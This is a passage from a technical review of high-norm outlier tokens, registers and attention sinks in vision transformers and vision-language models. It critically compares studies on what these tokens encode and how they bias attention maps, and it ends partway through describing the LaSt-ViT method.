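In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) studied how widely features gather information in three versions of CLIP that have a separate group of high-norm tokens. They first ran a simple test on these outliers.

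In one experiment, researchers enlarge an image so that it is one patch wider and taller than the model's grid, then take one crop from the top left and another from the bottom right. For a 14 by 14 grid, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. Each shared patch has a different position embedding in each crop, and each crop includes a strip of the image that the other lacks. If a patch's own pixels determined whether it becomes an outlier, the outliers would fall on the same parts of the image in both crops.

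Ro and colleagues measured the movement by comparing maps of the CLS token's attention to the outliers in the two crops. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that attention weight must move to turn one map into the other. The table gives this distance in patches, over 1,000 images.

| CLIP model | Ordinary patches | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| Large | 1.33 | 4.41 |
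| Large, 336-pixel images | 1.49 | 5.18 |

The two columns aren't quite comparable, because attention to ordinary patches is spread over a wide area and small changes partly cancel out, but the outlier distances are informative by themselves. The distance would be near 0 if outliers were tied to the pixels, and 1.4 if they were tied to fixed grid positions, since they would then move one patch across and one down relative to the picture. The measured distances are far larger than either. The base-sized DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2 gave distances between 6.0 and 7.2. Some of the distance could come from attention shifting between outliers that don't move, but the norm maps in the paper also show outliers moving to new places.

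DINOv2-B appears in that list, even though its final-layer norms form one narrow group, because Ro and colleagues measured norms one layer earlier, with a cutoff of 100. A small model can therefore have outliers that its final norm map doesn't show.

This result counts against reading a norm map as a map of objects, because moving the crop by the width of one patch barely shifts the objects but may move the brightest spots by several patches.

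### What the moving features hold

Ro and colleagues next trained TopK autoencoders on the final layer of each CLIP model, with 30 active features per token on average and dictionaries of 24,576 or 32,768 features. They gave every feature a Contextual Dependency Score. For feature $j$, they take the five images in which it is most active, make the two crops of each, and compare the feature's activation maps on the shared patches:

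$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

$M_{j,1}$ and $M_{j,2}$ are the two activation maps, each scaled to sum to one, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid. A feature that stays on the same dog's ear scores near zero. Most features scored low, but a smaller group scored clearly higher. In the base-sized model, the researchers set the cutoff at 0.14, which put 7,247 features in the high group.

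The high group is active mainly on outliers:

| CLIP model | Ordinary token: low group | Ordinary token: high group | Outlier: low group | Outlier: high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.5 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 83.5 |
| Large | 52.4 | 2.7 | 25.4 | 171.6 |
| Large, 336-pixel images | 50.9 | 8.9 | 89.3 | 173.7 |

Ro and colleagues interpret high scores as a sign of information about the whole image. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the score. A feature that meant only "this token is an outlier" would also score high, because it would move whenever the outliers move, yet it would contain no information about the image.

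The reconstruction results suggest that at least one such feature exists. In the base-sized model, outlier tokens needed about 13 active features, compared with 30 for all tokens. Their reconstructions were also closer to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.923 for all tokens. Tokens that share one dominant direction are this easy to reconstruct.

The researchers also subtracted one group's contribution from every patch token, averaged the tokens, and trained a new classifier on the result. In the base-sized model, ImageNet accuracy was 74.82% with nothing removed, 75.54% without the high group, and 64.86% without the low group. A segmentation score fell from 25.87 to 11.65 without the low group and barely changed without the high group. The high group is evidently unnecessary for these tasks as long as the other features are present.

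For the large model with 336-pixel images, accuracy rose from 80.69% to 82.11% without the high group and to 82.89% without the low group. So a lot of class information remains after the stable features are removed. It may not all be in the high group, because the subtraction also leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, about 11.5% of the variance in this model.

Subtracting the high group suppressed the outliers in the base-sized model and the first large model, and the remaining norms were higher around the objects in the example images. In the model with 336-pixel images, norms stayed high on the outliers and much of the background. Ro and colleagues didn't score these maps against object masks, so the improvement is only a visual impression from a few pictures, but it suggests that the outliers may obscure a usable signal in some versions of CLIP.

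### Nearly the same token in every image

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that high-norm tokens contain a constant bias. The study used LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that passes the patch tokens of a CLIP encoder to a language model. Fan, Tong and colleagues selected every token with a final-layer norm above 75, averaged the selected tokens within each image, and compared the averages across 1,000 random images. All the cosine similarities exceeded 0.99.

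Fan and colleagues also found that the vocabulary entry closest to these tokens in the language model's input space was the word fragment "igh", which has no obvious connection to any picture. When they deleted the cluster before it reached the language model, the average score over 12 benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. They conclude that the tokens are redundant placeholders and don't hold image-level meaning.

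The deletion result is weaker evidence than the similarity. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens and only a few of them have such large norms, so deleting the same number of ordinary tokens might also make no difference. Fan and colleagues ran a random-deletion control only for another cluster, which contains about 30% of the tokens. They also found no such repetitive clusters in the newer systems Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL, so the result may not extend beyond older CLIP encoders.

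An experiment on the same kind of encoder appears to show the opposite. Using COCO images, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, averaged the tokens with norms above 100, typically three to five per image in LLaVA-1.5, and trained linear probes on the averages. For comparison, they averaged five random ordinary tokens. SigLIP, a second image-text encoder, has its own norm cutoff.

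| Probe | Chance | CLIP, ordinary | CLIP, high-norm | SigLIP, ordinary | SigLIP, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 10% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 64.7% | 85.0% |
| Brightness of the scene | 25% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 72.2% |
| Number of objects | 25% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |

CLIP's high-norm tokens identify the main object 86.5% of the time, so they must contain image content. However, they give almost no indication of which quarter of the image the object is in. A token can therefore contain good information about what the main object is even when neither the token's position nor its content shows where that object is.

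The cutoffs probably don't explain the conflict. Luo and colleagues describe a wide gap between the two kinds of token in CLIP, with norms falling from 177.7 to 47.5 in one example, so cutoffs of 75 and 100 should select mostly the same tokens.

### How a token can be almost constant and still identify the object

Both results can be correct because they measure different parts of the same vector. Write the outlier in image $i$ as $x_i=c+s_i$, where $c$ is the same for every image and $s_i$ depends on the image. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that $s_i$ is at right angles to $c$ and to the corresponding part of any other image, and always has the same length $\|s\|$. The cosine similarity between outliers from two images is then

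$$\cos(x_i,x_j)=\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|s\|^2}=\frac{1}{1+(\|s\|/\|c\|)^2}$$

If the image-specific part is a tenth as long as the constant part, the similarity is 0.990. In an encoder where outliers have norms near 178, a tenth is about 18, which is substantial compared with ordinary tokens, whose entire norms are mostly below 60.

The constant part $c$ of a token $x_i=c+s_i$ doesn't affect what a linear probe can learn. The probe computes $Wx_i+b=Ws_i+(Wc+b)$, and because $Wc$ is the same for every image, training can choose $b$ to cancel it. The probe therefore responds only to differences in $s_i$, whereas cosine similarity mostly measures $c$. *Bifocal* similarly splits CLIP tokens after LayerNorm into one shared high-norm direction and a remainder orthogonal to it.

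In DINOv2-G, high-norm outlier tokens point in nearly the same direction across images but still carry information about the image's class. The average outliers in different images are only 5.5 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.995), yet a linear probe predicts the ImageNet class from a single outlier about 69% of the time.

The split may also explain the word fragment, because the nearest vocabulary entry depends mostly on $c$. Luo and colleagues instead passed image tokens through all layers of the language model while preventing them from exchanging information. In 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, high-norm tokens often produced words for the main object, and ordinary tokens did so far less, so the later layers could apparently recover the smaller part.

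The norm comes almost entirely from $c$. When $\|s\|$ is a tenth of $\|c\|$, the token is only 0.5% longer than $c$.

### Whether the network uses the summary

A high-norm token can therefore contain both a constant bias and a summary of the image. Researchers still disagree about whether the rest of the network needs the image-specific part.

Luo and colleagues argue that the language model uses the summary in high-norm tokens. When they gave it only those tokens, it performed well on questions about the overall content of simple images. Without them, it did better on questions about local details. However, the first test shows only that the model can use the summary when it has nothing else, not that it relies on the summary when all the patches are available. Luo and colleagues also measured 1.13% of the attention per high-norm token and 0.15% per ordinary one, but Fan and colleagues write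 that the language model largely disregards high-norm tokens.

The evidence on registers is also divided. Sun and colleagues' results with fixed registers suggest that ImageNet classification does not need the image-specific part of registers. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that registers contain useful information beyond that in the CLS token and improve performance on several tasks.

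To separate the three readings, researchers could use one model with a clear gap between outlier and ordinary token norms, at a layer where the outliers have already formed. They could paste cut-out objects onto different backgrounds to make, for example, images of a dog on gravel, the same dog on grass, and a car on the same gravel. They could then replace the outliers in one image with the average outlier, with outliers from an image that shares only the background, or with outliers from an image that shares only the object.

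If none of the replacements changes the output, the outliers act as a constant bias. If outliers from the car image push the answer towards "car", the network is using object information in them. If only a change of background matters, texture is the better explanation. The test should include detailed questions as well as classification, and a control that replaces the same number of ordinary tokens. Researchers would also have to repeat the replacement after every later layer, because attention could otherwise refill the tokens with information from the original image.

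## How the norm biases attention maps

In several models, the patches with the largest norms are also the brightest in the attention map. This is unexpected because LayerNorm gives all patch tokens nearly the same length before an attention block processes them, which should remove any advantage of a large norm. *Bifocal* derives how this can happen.

### How length turns into direction

An outlier token has a large norm because a few of its entries are enormous, and these are the same entries in every image. It therefore differs from an ordinary token in direction as well as norm. LayerNorm shrinks the token as a whole, so these entries still dominate its direction afterwards.

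Let $z_j$ be the token of patch $j$ after LayerNorm, and $\|z\|$ its length, which is about the same for every patch. Let $v$ be the direction that the outliers share, written as a vector of length 1. Each token then splits into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$z_j=\|z\|\Big(\rho_j\,v+\sqrt{1-\rho_j^2}\;u_j\Big)$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the cosine of the angle between $z_j$ and $v$. *Bifocal* calls this cosine the norm alignment of the patch. The vector $u_j$, also of length 1, is the direction of the rest of the token. The larger the enormous entries were before LayerNorm, the closer $\rho_j$ is to 1.

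The attention logit, the score of a patch before the softmax, is $q^\top W_k z_j/\sqrt{d_h}$. Here $q$ is the CLS query, with $d_h$ entries, and $W_k$ is the learned matrix that turns tokens into keys. The logit is linear in $z_j$, so it splits in the same way as the token:

$$\mathrm{logit}_j=G\rho_j+g_j,\qquad G=\frac{\|z\|\,q^\top W_k v}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad g_j=\sqrt{1-\rho_j^2}\;\frac{\|z\|\,q^\top W_k u_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

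The gain $G$ is the same for all patches of an image, so $G\rho_j$ is a bonus that depends only on how closely the patch aligns with $v$. The term $g_j$ depends on the patch's content. The softmax takes the exponential of the logit, which turns the sum into a product:

$$a_j=\eta_j\,c_j,\qquad \eta_j=e^{G\rho_j},\qquad c_j=\frac{e^{g_j}}{Z}$$

$Z$ scales the weights so that they add up to one. The attention weight $a_j$ is a content score $c_j$ multiplied by a norm factor $\eta_j$.

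An invented example shows how large this factor can be. Two patches each have a component of length 10 perpendicular to $v$ and differ only along $v$. The example uses a gain of 8 and ignores LayerNorm's centring and learned scales.

| | Short token | Long token |
|---|---|---|
| Component along $v$ | 5 | 100 |
| Norm before LayerNorm | 11.2 | 100.5 |
| Alignment $\rho$ | 0.45 | 0.995 |
| Bonus $G\rho$ | 3.58 | 7.96 |
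| Norm factor $e^{G\rho}$ | 36 | 2,865 |

If the content terms are equal, the high-norm token receives about 80 times as much attention as the low-norm one, even though its norm was only nine times as large before LayerNorm removed the difference.

The advantage levels off quickly as the norm grows. Raising the long token's component from 100 to 200 almost doubles its norm but raises the cosine only from 0.995 to 0.999, which adds 3% to its attention weight. Two outliers with these values would look very different in a norm map but nearly identical in the attention map.

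The content term also depends on the norm, because it contains the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho_j^2}$. This factor is 0.89 for the short token and 0.10 for the long one, so the long token's content counts about a ninth as much. Suppose both patches match the query equally well, and this match would add 2 to the logit of a token with no component along $v$. It then adds 1.79 for the short token and 0.20 for the long one, and the ratio of their attention weights falls from 80 to 16. The long token still gets far more attention, even though its content barely affects its logit.

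The sign and size of $G$ differ between attention heads. In a head with a gain of −8, the long token would receive 1/80 as much attention as the short token. Averaging attention maps over heads mixes these effects, and outliers appear as bright spots when heads with a large positive gain dominate the average.

### Measurements on CLIP

*Bifocal* checks the derivation on the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using four collections of photographs. In each image, it singles out the eight patches with the largest norms (1.4% of the grid). The table gives medians over the images.

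| Images | Attention on the eight longest tokens | Relative to an ordinary patch | Logit variance explained by alignment | Logit variance explained by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 22% | 19 times | 67% | 17% |
| TextVQA | 17% | 14 times | 59% | 16% |
| RefCOCO testA | 21% | 18 times | 67% | 18% |
| RefCOCO testB | 22% | 19 times | 63% | 14% |

The direction $v$ was nearly the same in every image, with an average cosine of 0.96 between images. Alignment with $v$ explained about four times as much of the variation in the logits as the norm did, as expected if LayerNorm removes a token's length and keeps its direction.

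Both percentages probably understate the role of the norm because they come from straight-line fits. Alignment levels off as the norm grows, so a straight line would fit poorly even if the norm determined the alignment completely. The alignment figures can also be too high, because two ordinary patches may differ in alignment when they show different things, and the fit then attributes some of their content to $v$.

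The bias extends beyond the outliers. The attention map and the norm map correlated at 0.30 to 0.54 over all patches, and at 0.25 to 0.49 without the eight patches with the largest norms. These results all come from one encoder, however, and the mechanism may not explain every attention spike. In DINOv2-L, for instance, some patches dominate the attention map without having a large norm in the final layer.

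*Bifocal* also compares the maps with bounding boxes, using 600 images from each of five collections in which a phrase describes one object. Among the eight patches with the most attention, about six in ten were also among the eight longest tokens. Only 10% of these top-ranked patches lay inside the box, which is below chance. Ranking the patches by norm did worse still. This is close to a top-patch test of the norm map, and in this encoder the map clearly fails it. (The described object isn't always the main subject of the photograph, so the test is not quite the one a reader of heatmaps would want.)

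### Subtracting the norm from the attention map

If attention is a norm factor times a content score, it would be useful to separate the two, but neither can be observed directly. *Bifocal* approximates the separation. With $\bar\eta$ and $\bar c$ as the averages over the image, the product can be written as

$$a_j=\bar c\,\eta_j+\bar\eta\,c_j-\bar\eta\,\bar c+(\eta_j-\bar\eta)(c_j-\bar c)$$

The term $\bar c\,\eta_j$ depends only on the norm factor, and $\bar\eta\,c_j$ ranks the patches by content. Removing $\bar c\,\eta_j$ would leave the content term, a constant and the final product, which is small wherever the norm factor is near its average.

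The norm factor generally rises with the norm, so *Bifocal* uses the norm as a stand-in for it. The method smooths the attention map and the norm map, fits a straight line that predicts a patch's attention from its norm, and subtracts the prediction. What remains is attention that the norm doesn't explain. (The norms are those of the tokens after the chatbot's projector, a small network that converts them for the language model.)

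The correction works only in part. Before it, 64% to 75% of the patches with the top 5% of norms were also in the top 10% by attention. Afterwards, 46% to 50% still were, compared with 10% by chance. The subtraction does not remove the final product in the formula, which is large for outliers because their norm factor is far above average. Even so, more of the top-ranked patches fell inside the boxes after the correction.

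The fit can also remove real information about objects, which is the larger danger. In an invented example, an image has 16 patches and the norm has no influence on attention. The four object patches have norm 50 and attention 0.10 each, purely because of their content, while the twelve background patches have norm 30 and attention 0.05 each. A straight line fits all these values exactly, so the corrected map is zero everywhere and no longer shows the object.

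The same would happen if the object patches had the lower norms, because the fit removes any linear relation between the two maps. *Bifocal* acknowledges that the correction also removes whatever varies with the norm. The risk seems acceptable in CLIP, since its largest norms lie mostly on background. In a model whose norms follow objects even moderately well, the correction could make a good attention map worse. Using it therefore requires some knowledge of how norms relate to objects in that model, and the correction can't provide that knowledge.

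### When the final attention map explains little of the output

An attention map might not explain the model's output even if the norm didn't affect the map. People who read the map usually assume that the CLS token summarizes the image by collecting information from the patches it attends to. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) calls this the patch integration assumption and tests it on the four public sizes of DINOv2 with registers.

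They first added up the attention that the CLS token gives to patches and to registers in the final layer, using photographs from the COCO dataset. The small and base models attended mostly to patches, while the large and giant models attended more to registers. In the giant model, the split varied a great deal between images, and in some images the patches received almost no attention.

They then recomputed the output of the final attention block twice, once with all attention to the registers set to zero and once with all attention to the patches set to zero. To compare each result with the full output, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

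$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

$X$ and $Y$ have one row per image, with the average over the images subtracted. $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows in $X$, so CKA measures whether the same images have similar outputs in both sets. It is 1 when $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are equal up to an overall scale.

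In the small and base models, the output from patches alone agreed almost perfectly with the full output. This agreement fell sharply as the models grew, and in the giant model the registers alone reproduced the full output better than the patches alone did. So the giant model's attention map is clean, but it shows only attention to the patches, which contribute less to the output of the final attention step than the registers do.

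The study also reports two weaker pieces of evidence. For one photograph, the giant model's patch contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the output that includes the registers, so the two were almost at right angles. A large constant vector from the registers could cause this on its own, even if all the information specific to the image came from the patches. CKA avoids this problem because it subtracts the average.

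In the other result, a classifier trained on the full output did badly on the patch-only output of the two larger models. It was trained on one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and on no patch-only outputs, so some of its errors may come from the missing constant instead of missing class information. Training a classifier on the patch-only outputs would have been a fairer test.

Like registers, the CLS token's own previous value can supply information that doesn't come directly from the patches. Each layer adds its output to the existing CLS token, which may already contain most of the final summary. In the original DINOv2 without registers, Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the vectors that the final CLS token receives from the patches and from its own previous value. In the giant model, the previous value dominated, and the CLS token was already very similar to its final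 form one layer earlier. The last attention map then shows only the source of a small final change.

This may also explain a finding that seems to conflict with these results: Sun and colleagues could replace all registers with their averages without lowering the giant model's ImageNet accuracy. If the CLS token has already gathered the class information in earlier layers, the registers can dominate the last attention step without being needed for classification. Lappe and Giese left the CLS token's previous value out of their register comparison, so the two findings are about different quantities.

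They argue that registers contain information about the image. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but this was due to a few huge entries. LayerNorm's learned scales, which the invented example above leaves out, shrink those entries before attention, so the mechanism in *Bifocal* could be weaker in this model than in CLIP.

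Any information about an image in the registers and the CLS token originally came from patches, in earlier layers. The experiments show that the last layer's attention map is a poor guide to which patches that information came from, not that large models ignore the patches.

### Attention sinks and the vectors they carry

A token can receive a great deal of attention and still contribute little. The survey by Su and colleagues makes this mismatch part of the definition of an attention sink, which must both attract an extreme share of the attention and contain little relevant information. They identify candidates by comparing the total attention a token receives with the average over all tokens:

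$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}A_{i,j}>\tau\cdot\mu_A$$

$A_{i,j}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu_A$ is the average total attention a token receives. The survey mentions 1,000 as a value used for $\tau$, which is too high for most vision transformers. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so $\mu_A$ is exactly 1 and no token can receive more than $L$. An encoder with 576 patches and a CLS token has $L = 577$, so it could never have a sink by this rule, however uneven its attention.

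To measure a token's contribution, one has to include the vector that attention takes from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simple way to do so. They wrote the output of an attention head for token $i$ as a weighted sum:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

The term $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the usual attention weight, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ multiplied by the head's output matrix $W^O$. The learned matrix $W^V$ and bias $b^V$ produce the value vector. Norm-weighted attention replaces $\alpha_{i,j}$ with $\|\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\|$, the attention weight multiplied by the length of $f(x_j)$.

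The length in this formula is that of the value vector, which can be tiny even when the token norm is huge. This happens if the value matrix maps the direction $v$ to almost nothing, as OpenCLIP's appears to do.

Suppose an image has 575 patches like the short invented token and one like the long one, and the value matrix removes the component along $v$. The long token receives 80 times as much attention as each of the others, or 12% of the total. But its value vector is only a ninth as long as theirs, so it contributes 1.5% of the summed lengths of the attention-weighted value vectors. The attention map would show a bright spot at a patch that contributes very little to the attention head's output.

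Kobayashi and colleagues tested norm-weighted attention on BERT, a language model, with 992 text samples from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, although changing that attention hardly affects BERT's predictions. The separator contributes little when measured by norm-weighted attention. The rank correlation between the separator's attention weights and the lengths of its vectors was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shortest where the weights were largest. The correlation for ordinary words was −0.06.

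Norm-weighted attention had a similar advantage in a German-to-English translation model. Matching each English word to the German word with the largest norm-weighted attention gave more accurate pairs than using the attention weight alone. This is useful evidence because the correct pairs were known independently of the model.

Su and colleagues describe a vision transformer in which background patches near the image border receive most of the attention but have small value vectors, like BERT's separator. Norm-weighted maps should therefore suppress many of the bright spots on background. They still don't account for direction, and two long vectors that point opposite ways can cancel in the sum. They also cover only one layer at a time, so they don't solve the problem Lappe and Giese found.

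### Removing the sinks from a chatbot's attention map

If sinks contribute almost nothing, removing them should change the attention map but not the model's behaviour. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* on ten vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures. The attention map here instead shows how strongly the words of a question attend to each image token inside the language model. They used photographs from V*, a benchmark in which each question is about a small object whose bounding box is known.

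An image token counted as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention for image tokens. In seven models, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest. Replacing the original question with a generic one barely changed which tokens were sinks.

Language models also have a sink in the text, usually at the very start of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of the visual sinks point in the same direction as the key of this text sink. To test whether this direction causes the high attention, they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. As in *Bifocal*, the key's direction attracts attention regardless of what the token shows.

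To remove the sinks, they changed only this direction. With $\hat u$ as a vector of length 1 along the text sink's key, the edit for each sink's key $k_j$ is

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\Big(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle-\operatorname{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'},\hat u\rangle\Big)\,\hat u$$

This gives the sink the same component along $\hat u$ as a typical image token and leaves the values and queries unchanged. The table shows the results before and after the edit for six of the models.

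| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Most-attended token inside the box | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4% → 3% | 28% → 23% | 68% → 61% | 81% |
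| Gemma-4-12B | 15% → 13% | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% | 85% |

In the first four models, the attention map changed completely, but the answers hardly changed. The brightest token was inside the object's box in 47% of the images, which is far above chance because the boxes cover only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. The attention freed by the edit went back to the text sink, so the object didn't gain any. It became the brightest part of the image because the sinks there no longer outranked it.

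The value vectors explain why the answers didn't get worse. In these four models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. When Zhang and colleagues instead moved the freed attention to the rest of the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B but accuracy stayed flat, so more attention on the right object doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers.

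The last two rows of the table are exceptions for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-2B had only weak sinks, and the edit accidentally created a strong new one in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited restored its accuracy to about the normal level. In Gemma-4, most layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens can't attend to the text sink. The image sinks seem to take its place, but they have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in those layers. The attention maps look much like those of the other models, so you can tell that these sinks matter only by checking their value vectors.

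The cleaned map is better for finding objects. Zhang and colleagues let the models zoom in on the most-attended region whenever a model became uncertain during an answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% with the cleaned one. Blanking out the brightest tokens was less effective. On 100 images, that model's most-attended token fell inside the box 20% of the time with blanking and 45% with the edit.

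They also tested whether the norm of an image token inside the language model identifies the sinks. In the three larger Qwen3-based models, the norm separated sinks from other tokens almost perfectly. In the smallest Gemma-4, its AUC was 0.25, so sinks tended to have smaller norms than other image tokens. In Pixtral-12B, the sink had a large norm, but never the largest in the image, because some non-sink tokens at the border had larger norms.

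## Classifiers whose best-matching patches lie off the object

Registers remove the high-norm outliers from a model's patch tokens, but the remaining tokens can still point in directions that have little to do with the main object. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, by Cheng Shi, Yizhou Yu and Sibei Yang, tests this by comparing each patch token's direction with the CLS token's.

### Comparing each patch with the CLS token

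The CLS token summarises the whole image, so one might expect the patch tokens most similar to it to lie on the main object. Shi and colleagues measure the similarity with a cosine, which they call the patch score:

$$s_j=\frac{x_j\cdot x_{\mathrm{CLS}}}{\|x_j\|\,\|x_{\mathrm{CLS}}\|}$$

The patch score is a cosine, so doubling the norm of $x_j$ leaves it unchanged. This is therefore a test of direction, and a bad result doesn't by itself count against the norm map. Convolutional networks have no CLS token, so the average of their final activation vectors takes its place.

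Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch falls inside the object's bounding box. It is the same as the top-patch test, except that it uses patch scores instead of norms and a box instead of a mask. The images come from the ImageNet validation set, and each has one annotated object. ResNet, in the table below, is a standard convolutional network.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
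|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Image-text pairs (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Images only (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |

Registers removed the high norms from the first two ViTs, but Point-in-Box fell slightly in both. DINO's ViT never had high norms and scores only a few points higher than the other two. Removing the high norms therefore doesn't move the best-matching patch onto the object.

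The comparison can favour ResNet because its global vector is the average of the same vectors that the test compares with it. Longer vectors pull this average more strongly towards their own direction, and Wei and colleagues found that long vectors in convolutional classifiers tend to lie on the object. The norm can therefore help a ResNet on this test even though cosine similarity divides it out. A ViT's CLS token is not an average of its final patch tokens, so the norm doesn't help it in this way.

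### What a random patch would score

Shi and colleagues don't report the chance level, which should be close to the average share of the image that the box covers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the object occupies 35.8% of the image area in the average ImageNet category. This is only a rough guide, because that average includes images with several objects, and an object photographed alone may well fill more of the image.

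If chance is around 36%, the supervised ViT is a little better than chance at 42.7%, and OpenCLIP with registers is about at chance at 37.6%. The best-matching patch would then have hardly any relation to the object. These scores would not indicate a preference for the background, because that would put them clearly below chance.

Separate evidence for such a preference comes from Shi and colleagues, who plotted the scores of foreground and background patches. The foreground patches clustered at lower scores, and background patches dominated the high end. Point-in-Box could miss part of this preference, because a box usually includes some background around the object, and a patch there still counts as a hit.

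Always picking the centre of the image would be a tougher baseline. Point-in-Box closely resembles the pointing game, an older test of whether the brightest pixel of a saliency map falls on the object. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that always pointing at the centre is surprisingly accurate in that game, so the ViTs may do worse than this baseline.

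*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) raises a different objection to the pointing game, that the misses may be the most informative cases. If a classifier uses the background, a good saliency map should point there. Whether the ViTs' misses are errors therefore depends on which patches they need to classify an image.

### Masking the best and worst matches

Shi and colleagues tested this on a base-sized ViT trained on ImageNet labels. They ranked each image's patches by patch score, masked the highest- or lowest-scoring ones in the input, and classified the image again.

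Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy and at some masking levels raised it by as much as 1.2%. Masking the same share starting with the lowest-scoring cut accuracy by up to 60%. The classifier evidently does not need the pixels in the patches that best match its CLS token, so a map of patch scores would be a misleading guide to what matters for the classification.

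The paper takes this result as support for the idea that the model relies on background patches, although masking patches a model relies on should normally hurt its performance. The paper's explanation is that attention spreads information about the object into the background tokens, so the network can use those tokens without their pixels.

The experiment can't confirm the second half of that claim. A masked patch still produces a token, and that token can collect information from the rest of the image. If the network didn't use the background tokens, masking their pixels would be just as harmless. To tell these possibilities apart, one would have to overwrite the tokens inside the network and leave the pixels unchanged.

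### Lazy aggregation and two attempts to prevent it

Lazy aggregation is thought to result from coarse image-level labels and attention that reaches every patch. This attention can spread information about the object to background patches. Because background patches usually outnumber object patches, the model can reach a low loss early in training by collecting that information from the background into the CLS token.

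Shi and colleagues tracked Point-in-Box while training a ViT and a ResNet with the same settings. The ViT's score was always below the ResNet's and barely moved, from about 42 to 44, while the ViT's accuracy climbed. The poor matching was there from the start, whereas DINOv2's high-norm outliers appear only after a third of the training, so the outliers can't be its original cause. But the score would also stay near chance if the training loss didn't constrain the patch scores, without the network having learned a shortcut.

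They then tried to weaken each of the two causes. To reduce the number of background tokens, they trained a base-sized ViT with patches 28 pixels wide instead of 16. The share of background tokens fell by about 10%, Point-in-Box rose from 44 to 52, and accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%.

The chance level may have risen along with the score. If "10%" means percentage points, the share of tokens on the object grew by 10 points, more than the model's 8-point gain. If it means a relative drop from 64% background, the object's share grew by about 6 points, still most of that gain. The effect on the Point-in-Box chance level depends on how the test treats patches on the edge of the box, which the paper doesn't specify.

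The other experiment restricted attention in a small ViT to windows four patches wide.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| Four of the layers | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8 |

This comparison is better evidence because the patches keep their size and chance stays the same. Using windows in every layer added 9.7 points but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Using them in only four layers added 2 points, a gain that is harder to interpret without repeated training runs, because the unmodified small ViT already scores about 7 points more than the base-sized ViT in the first table.

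Long-range attention therefore seems to contribute to the mismatch. But the result doesn't show that the network was using the background as a shortcut, because windows also force each token to represent its own surroundings, which would probably improve the match with the object anyway.

### A CLS token built from selected patches

Shi and colleagues propose a remedy, LaSt-ViT, that changes how the model forms its CLS token. It averages selected patch tokens from the end of the network, choosing them separately for each entry of the vector.

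To choose the patches, the method treats the entries of a token as a signal and smooths it with a low-pass filter, which damps rapid changes from one entry to the next. It then compares the smoothed token $\hat x_i$ of patch $i$ with the original at each entry $k$:

$$S_{i,k}=\frac{\hat x_{i,k}}{|\hat x_{i,k}-x_{i,k}|+\varepsilon}$$

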